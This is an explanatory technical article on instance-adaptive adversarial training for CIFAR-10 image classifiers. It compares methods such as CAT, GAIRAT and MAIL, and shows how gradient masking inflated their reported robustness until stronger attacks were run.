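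This rule fits Cheng and colleagues' argument poorly. The easy image, still far from the boundary, gets a label of about 0.72, while the hard image, which the attack has just moved across the boundary, gets about 0.87 under the 2020 rule because its budget is smaller. The 2022 pseudocode, as printed, resets the hard image's budget to zero before computing the label, so it trains on that image with a fully certain label. The rule makes more sense as a response to label noise that grows with the budget, but it doesn't account for how ambiguous the original image was.

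Softened labels also reduce the gap between the true class's score and the others. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack targets this gap directly, by lowering the logit margin φ instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$L_i = \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) + \max\{-\phi^{y}(x_i+\delta_i),\, -\kappa\}$$

The first term is cross-entropy with the softened label. The second falls as the logit margin on the attacked image grows, until the margin reaches κ. The 2020 paper sets κ to 10. It calls the version with only the first term CAT-CE and the version with both CAT-MIX.

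### CAT's 73% robust accuracy

The figures below are percentages from Cheng and colleagues' comparison of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They took the results for other methods from earlier papers, so the attacks vary somewhat in strength. For CAT, both attacks used 20 steps and random restarts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 50.73 |
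| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 51.98 |
| CAT-CE | 93.48 | 73.38 | 61.88 |
| CAT-MIX | 89.61 | 73.16 | 71.67 |

The introduction to the CAT paper reports accuracies of 73% under PGD, 71% under C&W and 93.48% on clean examples, but no single network achieved all three. The clean accuracy is from CAT-CE and the C&W result is from CAT-MIX.

If these results held up, CAT would almost match the top network on RobustBench, which came four years later and used far more training data. In 2026, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reported only 55.38% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 5,000 generated images.

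CAT appears to have no published AutoAttack evaluation. *AGKD-BML* (2021), which proposes a different defence, noted that Cheng and colleagues had tested CAT on CIFAR-10 only with PGD and C&W, and compared its own method with CAT in that setting.

Cheng and colleagues' results give good reason to suspect gradient masking. On VGG-16, CAT had 75.54% accuracy under 100-step PGD but 51.81% under the C&W attack with the same number of steps. For standard adversarial training, the two figures were 36.36% and 37.89%. CAT's 24-point gap means that the PGD attack, which uses the cross-entropy loss, missed adversarial examples that the C&W attack found, and the C&W attack may have missed others. CAT-MIX nearly closed the gap on the Wide ResNet, but it was trained on the loss that the C&W attack uses.

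The 2020 paper also reports that CAT's accuracy curve becomes "quite flat" as the test budget increases towards 0.07, or about 18/255. Accuracy should keep falling, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more. A flat curve often means that the attack is failing to find perturbations that would fool the model.

Cheng and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Raising PGD to 1,000 steps with 20 restarts lowered the VGG-16 result only to 75.17%, but more steps don't help much if the gradient points the wrong way. They also tried adversarial examples made for ordinarily trained networks, which left the Wide ResNet at 88.66%, but such examples are a weak test of a robust network. One robust network in *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (Yang and Xu, 2022) kept 86.79% accuracy against examples made for an ordinary network and only 64.25% against examples made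 for an adversarially trained one.

Nobody has shown exactly why PGD struggles on CAT networks. Softened labels are a plausible cause, since Ma and colleagues singled out label smoothing as a major source of misleading gradients. The ablation on VGG-16 points the same way:

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.32 | 36.63 |
| Softened labels only | 80.25 | 43.0 |
| Individual budgets only | 87.91 | 38.59 |
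| CAT (both) | 84.22 | 75.54 |

Individual budgets alone produced a similar pattern to IAAT, with a large gain in clean accuracy and a small one in robustness. Softened labels alone didn't change clean accuracy. Together, the two changes added 39 points of measured robustness, compared with about two and six separately. Cheng and colleagues presented this as proof that each change depends on the other. Without results from a stronger attack, the jump could just as well mean that PGD had stopped working. CAT's gain in clean accuracy is real, because measuring it doesn't involve an attack, but its robust accuracy remains unknown.

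Adaptive labels can still help. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, mixed each original label with a running average of the network's outputs on the attacked image. Adding this to a fast training method raised a 34-layer Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 51.17%. Every image kept the same attack budget, so the improvement didn't depend on attacking some images less.

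### Should an image near the boundary get a weaker attack?

IAAT and CAT are both based on the premise that if a network can't defend an image against an attack of size 8/255, it should train on a weaker attack for that image. The clearest test of this premise is data-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT), which Yang and Xu presented at the ECCV conference in 2022. They worried that the predictions of a network under adversarial training are a poor measure of how far an attack has gone. They therefore trained a second classifier on the network's internal features, using only unaltered images, and reduced an image's attack budget when this classifier confidently misclassified the attacked version. No budget could exceed the usual 8/255.

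On ResNet-18, DAAT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.66% to 88.31%, while AutoAttack accuracy went from 43.66% to 44.32%. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 81.98% to 83.55% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.22% to 49.83%. So weaker attacks on some images can improve clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, measured here with AutoAttack rather than PGD. The gains in robustness are small and could be noise.

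The effect of weakening the attack seems to depend on how much it is weakened and on which images. Friendly adversarial training, another method from 2020, stops each attack soon after it crosses the decision boundary. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) compares Wide ResNets and lists 89.34% clean accuracy and 43.05% accuracy under AutoAttack for this method, against 86.06% and 46.26% for standard adversarial training. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for the friendly method came from another paper. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) takes a newer approach, ranking images by the network's confidence to set their attack budgets.

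Liu and colleagues suggest why using weaker attacks on hard images might help. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack throughout training, then trained networks on subsets of 10,000 images. Robust accuracy on test images didn't decline during training on the easiest 10,000, but it did on a random 10,000, and adversarial training failed on the hardest 10,000. On the full training set, the network fitted the easy images early and the hard ones late, and robust test error rose during the late phase. They also confirmed that instance-adaptive training gives the hard images smaller attack budgets.

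Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label, and it makes sense not to force the network to learn those. But Liu and colleagues also found that adding harder images to the training set could improve the network if training stopped early, so hard images evidently contain something worth learning.

As with MMA, an image that is easy to attack may stay that way if it is trained with only a weak attack. In IAAT the effect can also sustain itself, because if the hard image's margin stays at 5/255, the pressure to keep its budget small remains. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), which also sets perturbations for each image, warns that too little noise may not improve robustness.

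The available results are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. On both of Balaji and colleagues' networks, the share of vulnerable test images went up under IAAT, and the same subtraction for DAAT gives a rise from 41.0% to 44.0%. On balance, most of the additional images that these networks classify correctly are easy to attack. Even a small margin is an improvement for an image that standard training got wrong, but an image whose margin would have been 9/255 and is now 4/255 has become easier to attack. Robust accuracy at a single budget can't distinguish these cases, and none of the three papers reports how the margins of individual images changed from one training method to the other.

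The theory behind CAT is also in tension with its method. Cheng and colleagues give a bound on test error that depends on the average of 1/m, where m is a kind of margin that allows changes to both the network's input and its output. An image with m = 0.1 adds ten times as much to this average as one with m = 1, so the smallest margins dominate. They conclude that images near the boundary need large enough margins, yet CAT uses weaker attacks on exactly those images. Weaker attacks may still enlarge these margins if full-strength attacks were causing the network to stop fitting the images, but the bound doesn't show this.

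Raising the budgets of easy images may matter as much as lowering those of hard ones. When Yang and Xu raised DAAT's cap to 1.25 times the usual budget, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD increased from 48.89% to 51.72%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%. Only images that could withstand the stronger attack were likely to receive it. IAAT has no such cap on CIFAR-10, which may be how it kept its overall robustness while lowering the budgets of hard images.

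## GAIRAT: giving vulnerable examples more weight, and what stronger attacks showed

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) attacks every image at the usual budget, whereas IAAT and CAT use weaker attacks on the most vulnerable images. GAIRAT gives images near the decision boundary so much more weight that they dominate the update. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reported that this raised robust accuracy by about six percentage points with little loss of clean accuracy, but the gain disappeared under stronger attacks.

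### Limited capacity and too many easy images

Under ordinary training, a ResNet-18 can fit every CIFAR-10 training image. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that under adversarial training, neither this network nor larger ones came close to zero error on the attacked training images within 100 epochs. Extra parameters helped only a little. Larger perturbation budgets made the problem much worse, and at 16/255 the ResNet-18 could hardly fit the unaltered images either. The researchers' explanation is that the network has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly, and the volume of that neighbourhood grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. If capacity is this scarce, they argued, training should reserve it for the images that most affect the boundary's position.

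Standard adversarial training does roughly the opposite as it goes on. The number of images that PGD couldn't get the model to misclassify jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 30, and kept growing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attributed robust overfitting to this easy majority. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while it is still rising on training images. Later results from Liu and colleagues suggest that fitting the hard images causes it instead.

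The GAIRAT paper argues that hard images need extra weight, even though cross-entropy already favours them because their loss is larger. Its reason is that adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses on attacked images. The size of the loss then no longer separates important images from unimportant ones, so the weights must be based on something else.

### From attack steps to weights

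GAIRAT gets them by counting PGD steps. The attack takes K steps, normally ten, and κ is the number of steps that start with the image still correctly classified. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has κ = 0, and one that flips on the first step has κ = 1. An image that never flips has κ = 10. The weight is

$$w(\kappa) = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

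Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as κ grows. The constant λ shifts the curve. A very large λ gives every image a weight of 1, as in standard adversarial training, and a negative λ concentrates the weight on the most vulnerable images. The main experiments used λ = 0, and a variant built on TRADES used λ = −1.

| Image | κ | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = −1 |
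|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| Flips on the first step | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| Flips halfway | 5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Never flips | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the batch. If a batch has three images, one that flips on the first step, one that flips halfway and one that never flips, their shares with λ = 0 are 66.7%, 33.3% and 0.003%. Standard adversarial training would give each a third. An image that flips on the first step gets as much weight as about 22,000 images that never flip. In practice, GAIRAT drops the easy images from the update, at least until the boundary moves back towards them.

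The weights are all equal for the first half of training, because distance to the boundary means little until the network has learned a reasonable boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call the choice of weight function an open question. They also tried a linear function, which gives a weight of 1/11 to an image whose classification never flips, but the steeper tanh curve gave higher accuracy under PGD. Lowering λ also raised accuracy under PGD.

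### The gain under PGD

On WideResNet-32-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for standard adversarial training. GAIRAT's clean accuracy was lower, at 85.75% compared with 86.92%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

The GAIRAT paper already contained warning signs. Its TRADES variant beat plain TRADES by 6.9 points under 20-step PGD but by only 2.4 points under 40-step PGD with five random starts. An appendix mentions that accuracy fell to around 40% under the C&W attack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attributed the drop to a mismatch between the training and test attacks, and reported that standard adversarial training fell to a similar level.

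The GAIRAT paper reported one AutoAttack result, 59.64% for a network trained with 500,000 extra images, against 59.53% for the method it was based on. But the loss for that network instead used w to mix two attacks on each image, with weight w on the PGD example and 1 − w on the C&W example. The two weights always add up to 1, so easy images counted as much as vulnerable ones, and the result isn't evidence for giving vulnerable images more weight.

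### The re-evaluation

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT from its public code and changed the attack only by multiplying the network's logits by a constant before computing the loss that PGD maximizes. This can change the attack's direction. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100. The table gives robust accuracy in percent with the logits unscaled, as originally reported, and multiplied by ten.

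| Training | 20-step PGD | Same, rescaled | 40-step PGD, five starts | Same, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Rescaling weakened the attack on networks trained with standard and friendly adversarial training, but it lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under attack to below that of standard adversarial training. Running PGD for 200 steps without rescaling had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of adding more steps would not have caught the problem.

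Hitaj and colleagues explain the result as a subtle form of gradient masking: the weights bias the network towards some training images, and rescaling restores a useful gradient. That explanation is a little vague, since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, not its size. A likely mechanism is that the cross-entropy gradient blends the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. If two wrong classes have logits of 0.8 and 0.5, their directions are weighted 1.35 to 1, and the attack moves somewhere between them. Multiplying the logits by ten makes the ratio 20 to 1, so the attack concentrates on the class that is easier to reach. This would matter most for a network whose logits are close together.

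Other tests also indicate that GAIRAT's apparent robustness is specific to attacks on the cross-entropy loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) reports that the three parts of AutoAttack that don't use cross-entropy lowered a GAIRAT network's accuracy much further than the one that does. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that GAIRAT did worse against black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's gradients, than against 100-step PGD, which uses them. An attacker with more information should normally do more damage, so this also suggests that the gradients are misleading.

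Hitaj and colleagues expected GAIRAT to be susceptible to AutoAttack but didn't run it. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on WideResNet-28-10, where GAIRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.16% at 8/255, 15 points below that of standard adversarial training.

### Why step counts are a poor measure of distance

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe κ times the step size as an approximation to the distance from the boundary. The approximation is rough even with their own settings, because ten steps of 0.007 add up to 0.07, but the attack can't go farther than 0.031 from the image. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches that limit on the fifth step. After that, the attack can only search within the budget, so whether an image flips on the sixth step or the ninth mostly reflects how hard the search was.

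The number of PGD steps needed to flip an example also depends on the path the attack takes. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an image that 50 steps of PGD failed to flip because the loss stopped rising at about the 14th step. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size flipped it on the 15th step. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as one of the safest in the training set and given it almost no weight in the update. This mistake can perpetuate itself, because training then does little to push the decision boundary away from the image.

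A third problem is that κ takes only eleven values, and the highest covers a wide range of margins. Images with margins of 9/255 and 30/255 both get κ = 10. So does an image whose predicted label changes only on the last step, because the algorithm doesn't check the label again after that step. Wang and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images with κ = 10 were still easy to attack.

### MAIL: probabilities instead of steps

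The replacement that Wang and colleagues proposed is the probabilistic margin, the probability the network gives the true class minus the highest probability it gives any other class:

$$\text{PM}(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

It runs continuously from −1 to 1 and is zero on the boundary. It depends only on the image at which the network computes it, and not on how an attack got there. The method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), can use the unaltered image or the attacked one. The attacked image worked slightly better. Its weight, before normalisation, is

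$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\gamma\,(\text{PM}_i - b)\big)}$$

Here γ sets how sharply the weight falls and b sets where. Wang and colleagues used γ = 10 and b = −0.5 when they added the weights to standard adversarial training (MAIL-AT). For the TRADES version (MAIL-TRADES) they used γ = 2 and b = 0, and the weights applied only to the term that compares the clean and attacked outputs. Every image kept its full share of the clean loss. The two settings are very different:

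| Margin of the attacked image | Weight in MAIL-AT | Weight in MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (confidently wrong) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (confidently right) | 0.000002 | 0.17 |

MAIL-AT reduces the weight of safer images at least as sharply as GAIRAT does, and even an attacked image exactly on the boundary gets very little weight. In MAIL-TRADES, the safest possible image still gets about a seventh of the weight of the most vulnerable one.

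The results below are accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. PGD has 100 steps.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
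| ResNet-18 | MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Standard | 87.80 | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | MAIL-AT | 84.83 | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | MAIL-TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

Replacing the step count with a better measure of closeness recovered about 11 points of accuracy under AutoAttack on the small network and 7 on the large one, but reweighting still did slightly worse than standard adversarial training. MAIL-AT also still had much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, so the new measure fixed only part of the problem.

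MAIL-TRADES beat TRADES by 2.5 points on the small network and 0.5 on the large one, but lost more than two points of clean accuracy on each. The gain did not hold in the comparison by Xu and colleagues on WideResNet-28-10, where MAIL-TRADES scored 50.14% under AutoAttack and plain TRADES scored 54.28%.

### How bad are logit margins and probabilities as stand-ins?

The probabilistic margin is still measured at the network's output. In the linear example at the start, multiplying w and b by ten raises it from 0.38 to 0.999 without moving the boundary. This rescaling affects all images alike, so it doesn't change which ones look most vulnerable. The more serious problem is that the logits can change much faster around one image than another.

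Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin at an image and still change arbitrarily fast around it. In their construction, the logit margin is A at the image and falls by n per unit of distance in one direction, so the decision boundary is A/n away. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the network gives the true class a probability above 99.99%, but the boundary is only 0.01 away.

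This proves only what is possible, and the evidence from trained networks is more favourable to logit margins. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) used the FAB attack to estimate the margins of all 10,000 test images for a range of robust networks, most of them from RobustBench, and compared how the logit margin and the estimated margin ranked the images. The rank correlation was strong for most of the networks, reaching 0.86. At 0.86, the two measures put a random pair of images in the same order about 93% of the time.

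The two clear exceptions on CIFAR-10 were an MMA network and one trained with the later method of Xu and colleagues, which also works on margins directly. So the logit margin is often a good guide to which images are vulnerable after standard adversarial training or something close to it. Two exceptions are too few to be sure, but the logit margin may be a worse guide in training that treats images differently according to their distance from the boundary, which is where these methods use it.

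### What heavy weighting does to the easy images

If logit margins rank images reasonably well, poor measurement can't be the only reason that GAIRAT and MAIL-AT did badly. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) examined the logit margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images on a ResNet-18. Under standard adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and one well above it. Under GAIRAT, MAIL and similar methods, they formed a single sharp peak near zero, so reweighting had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones.

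They also analysed a simplified problem in which training can move an image's logits freely. With K classes, weight w and a long training time t, cross-entropy produces a logit margin of roughly

$$\phi \approx \log(K w t)$$

Raising an image's weight tenfold therefore adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to its logit margin, however long training lasts. Their alternative leaves the weights alone and, for images with small logit margins, switches to a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified problem, this loss eventually produces logit margins twice as large, whatever the weights. On real networks, it gave higher AutoAttack accuracy than standard adversarial training, GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA.

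As Kanai and colleagues acknowledge, a small logit margin is only dangerous if the logits can change enough within the budget, so the histograms alone don't prove that the easy images became vulnerable. But the rest of the evidence suggests that they did, and that images far from the boundary need continued training to stay there. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* also suggests that the older methods failed because they greatly reduced the influence of less vulnerable images, and its weighting scheme beat GAIRAT by 9.6 points under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES, which keeps a fair amount of weight on every image, was the only early method in the table above to improve on its unweighted counterpart under AutoAttack.

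### Attacking only the images with small logit margins

These results are from 2021 to 2023, but the idea of concentrating on images near the boundary has returned as a way to save computation. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch. Their selective adversarial training works as follows:

1. Compute the logit margin φ of every unaltered image in the batch.
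2. Give each image a selection weight of 1/|φ|, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero.
3. Draw a quarter of the batch at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights.
4. Run ten-step PGD at 8/255 on the selected images only.
5. Update the network on the average loss over the attacked images plus a multiple of the average loss over all the clean images.

For the first two epochs, images are selected uniformly at random. After that, three images with logit margins of 0.1, 1 and 5 would have an 89%, 9% and 2% chance of being selected in a single draw. Because the rule uses the absolute value of the margin, an image that the network gets badly wrong, with a margin of −5, is as unlikely to be attacked as one that it gets comfortably right, with a margin of 5. GAIRAT and MAIL, by contrast, give badly misclassified images the most weight.

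On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Ye and colleagues reported these accuracies in percent:

| Training | Clean | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| Attack every image | 78.73 | 38.02 |
| Attack a random quarter | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Attack a quarter chosen by logit margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |

Selection by logit margin appears to beat full adversarial training here, and to beat random selection by ten points. Training took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a 22% reduction, though the paper describes it as nearly twofold.

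The evaluation is too weak to support much more. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests, but their results tables contain only PGD. After GAIRAT, PGD alone is not enough to test a method that leaves out images with large logit margins. The ordinarily trained network kept 11.55% accuracy at a budget where such networks normally fall to zero, so the attack was probably missing adversarial examples. The fully trained baseline, at 38.02%, is also about 11 points below the ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues tested with a longer PGD attack in 2021.

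In October 2026, Asante and colleagues repeated the comparison on a similar network, with three runs of each method, and the advantage of logit margin over random selection disappeared. When they attacked 20% of each batch, selection by logit margin reached 31.92% accuracy under 50-step PGD and random selection reached 31.95%. Attacking every image gave 36.09%. Selection by logit margin also took 100 minutes, compared with 19 for full adversarial training. The slowdown probably comes from the implementation, since logit margins take only one pass through the network to compute.

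Their own method selects images by how much the logits change when the image is flipped, shifted or partly erased, relative to the change in the pixels. It reached 38.49% in 16 minutes while attacking a fifth of each batch. They argue that this detects instability around an image that a logit margin misses. But a mirrored photograph is much farther from the original than 8/255, so the score may reveal little about the region an attacker can reach. They, too, tested only with PGD.

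## How the boundary moves relative to each example during training

IAAT, GAIRAT and the other methods covered so far adjust training for each image based on how close it seems to be to the boundary. None of them checks whether the resulting update moves the boundary away from that image. An update combines the gradients from a whole batch, so it can lower the average loss and still move the boundary closer to some of the images.

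Early measurements of margins during training couldn't show how the boundary moved relative to each example, because they were averages, and an average can stay steady while some margins grow and others shrink. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the margins of 1,000 random images after every epoch. Under ordinary training, the average margin rose sharply in the first epoch and then gradually fell, even late in training when the error was already low. Adversarial training greatly reduced this decline.

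Xu and colleagues measured the boundary's movement separately for each example. They introduced their framework in a 2022 workshop paper, *Everyone Matters*, and published a fuller version at ICLR in 2023.

### Boundary speed

The framework treats training as continuous. The weights θ(t) change smoothly with training time t, and θ′(t) is their rate of change. The boundary speed of a correctly classified example x is the rate at which its margin changes:

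$$s(x,t) = \frac{d}{dt} R(x,t)$$

A positive speed means that the boundary is moving away from the example, and a negative speed means that it is approaching.

One could estimate the speed by searching for the nearest boundary point before and after an update and subtracting the two distances. But a single update changes the margin only slightly, and errors in the two searches could easily be larger than the change. Xu and colleagues instead derived a formula that needs only one search, using two facts about the nearest boundary point x̂: it stays on the boundary, and it is the nearest one. For the ℓ∞ norm, the argument goes as follows:

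1. As the weights change, x̂ moves but stays on the boundary, so its logit margin φ is always zero. The effect of moving x̂ and the effect of changing the weights must therefore cancel out: ∇ₓφ·x̂′ + ∇_θφ·θ′ = 0.
2. Because x̂ is the nearest boundary point, every pixel value that affects φ there differs from its original by exactly R, in the direction that lowers φ. If one of them had changed by less, changing it further would lower φ below zero, and a smaller overall perturbation would then be enough to reach the boundary. So x̂ = x − R·sign(∇ₓφ).
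3. The image x doesn't move, and the signs stay the same over a short enough time. The movement of x̂ is therefore x̂′ = −R′·sign(∇ₓφ), which makes the first term in step 1 equal to −R′ times the sum of the absolute values of ∇ₓφ.
4. Solving for R′ gives the boundary speed.

$$s(x,t) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi^y(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\lVert \nabla_x \phi^y(\hat{x}) \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the rate at which training raises the logit margin at the boundary point. The denominator is the rate at which the logit margin falls per unit of perturbation. The earlier calculation for the linear classifier, 0.03/4, divided the same two quantities. For Euclidean distances, the denominator is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

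The same formula without θ′ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi^y(\hat{x})}{\lVert \nabla_x \phi^y(\hat{x}) \rVert_1}$$

This gives the coefficient k(x) that MMA treats as a constant. It also lets a training method adjust the margins directly, as Xu and colleagues' Dyna-CAT and DyART do.

The formula also explains how a margin can shrink during training that is meant to enlarge it. Under gradient descent, θ′ is minus the average loss gradient over the n examples in the batch, so the speed of example i is a sum with one term per example:

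$$s(x_i) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta R_\theta(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_j$$

Example i contributes only one of these terms, and the terms from other examples can outweigh it. Its own term can also be negative, because standard adversarial training computes the loss gradient at the attacked image rather than at x̂, and the attacked image may be well past the boundary.

### What the formula assumes

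The derivation requires φ to be smooth in both the pixels and the weights around x̂, and x̂ to move continuously. It doesn't require x̂ to be the nearest boundary point overall. Any boundary point closer to the example than its neighbours on the boundary satisfies the same two conditions, and the formula gives the speed of that part of the boundary. This is useful in practice because no search can guarantee finding the nearest point on a deep network's boundary.

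Jumps in the nearest boundary point are a more serious problem. Suppose one part of the boundary is 3/255 from an image and moving away, while another is 5/255 from it and approaching. When both are 4/255 away, the nearest point jumps from one part to the other. The margin changes continuously, but the speed switches abruptly from positive to negative. A pocket of another class can also appear closer to the image than any existing boundary, which makes the margin itself drop suddenly. The formula holds between such events but doesn't predict them, so a positive speed before an update doesn't guarantee a larger margin afterwards.

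### Two examples and one threshold

Sometimes one margin can grow only if another shrinks. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with an example of class A at 0.2 and one of class B at 0.5. The classifier labels everything below a threshold of 0.3 as A and everything above it as B, so the margins are 0.1 and 0.2.

If the threshold moves up to 0.32, the margins become 0.12 and 0.18. As long as the threshold lies between the two examples, the margins add up to 0.3, so the two boundary speeds are equal and opposite. An objective that maximises the average margin therefore does not favour any threshold in that range over another.

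A negative speed can be harmless. With a budget of 0.14, only the first example is vulnerable at the start. Moving the threshold to 0.35 shrinks the second example's margin but protects both examples, since each then has a margin of 0.15. With a budget of 0.25, both examples are vulnerable at the start, and no threshold can protect both. Any small move of the threshold helps one and hurts the other, which is conflicting movement.

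### Why a network need not face this conflict everywhere

In one dimension, the same boundary point is nearest to both examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so two images will usually have different nearest boundary points, and a boundary that can bend may move away from both at once. The conflict is unavoidable only when two images of different classes are less than twice the perturbation budget apart.

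CIFAR-10 has no such pairs in its training set at the usual budget. Yang and colleagues also proved that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. Their proof constructs one that labels each input with the class of the closest example. If every pair of examples from different classes is at least 2r apart, an attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. In the one-dimensional example, this classifier puts the threshold at 0.35. On the CIFAR-10 training set, where the smallest distance between classes is 0.212, it gives every image a margin of at least 0.106, or about 27/255.

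But a trained network differs from a classifier that compares each input with a stored set of images. Changing a network's weights to push the boundary away from one image also moves the boundary in other places, and a small network may not be flexible enough to limit these side effects. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for training images that networks persistently misclassify under attack. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They attacked each network with ten-step PGD, using its weights from the epoch when it was most robust on test images. The table counts the images, out of 50,000, that all 60 networks got wrong or all 60 got right under this attack.

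| Network | All 60 wrong | All 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Lee and Chung conclude that limited capacity, rather than corrupted data, makes these images unlearnable. The left column supports this, since larger networks can defend many images that a ResNet-18 never does. The right column complicates it somewhat, because the number of images that every network defends also falls from ResNet-18 upwards, so the larger networks disagree more about which images they defend. More disagreement would shrink both columns even without any gain in capacity. The counts also don't show whether the boundary moved towards these images during training or never moved far enough away.

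### Measuring conflicting movement

Xu and colleagues looked for the conflict in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used group normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using only the image being classified. The more common batch normalisation uses averages over the whole batch during training, so the boundary around one image would depend on the other images in the batch.

They started from two networks, one trained ordinarily and the other partly robust after some adversarial training. They took one step of standard adversarial training from each, using a batch of training images, and computed the boundary speeds. Among the vulnerable images, those with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had a negative speed in the ordinarily trained network and 29.4% in the partly robust one, meaning that the step moved the boundary towards these images and away from the rest.

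Random steps would move the boundary towards half of the images on average, because reversing a step reverses the sign of every boundary speed. Standard adversarial training does much better than this, but it still fails to move the boundary away from many vulnerable images.

Because one step on one batch is weak evidence about training as a whole, Xu and colleagues also tracked the share of negative speeds throughout adversarial training. The share never reached zero, so the conflict isn't limited to the two starting points. But it did fall, so the figures near 29% shouldn't be read as typical of a full training run.

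The percentages also show only whether each margin is growing or shrinking, so a margin that is barely shrinking counts as much as one that is collapsing. Because they are measured at one moment, they can't distinguish images that lose margin in most updates, which is a problem, from images that lose a little in one update and gain more in the next.

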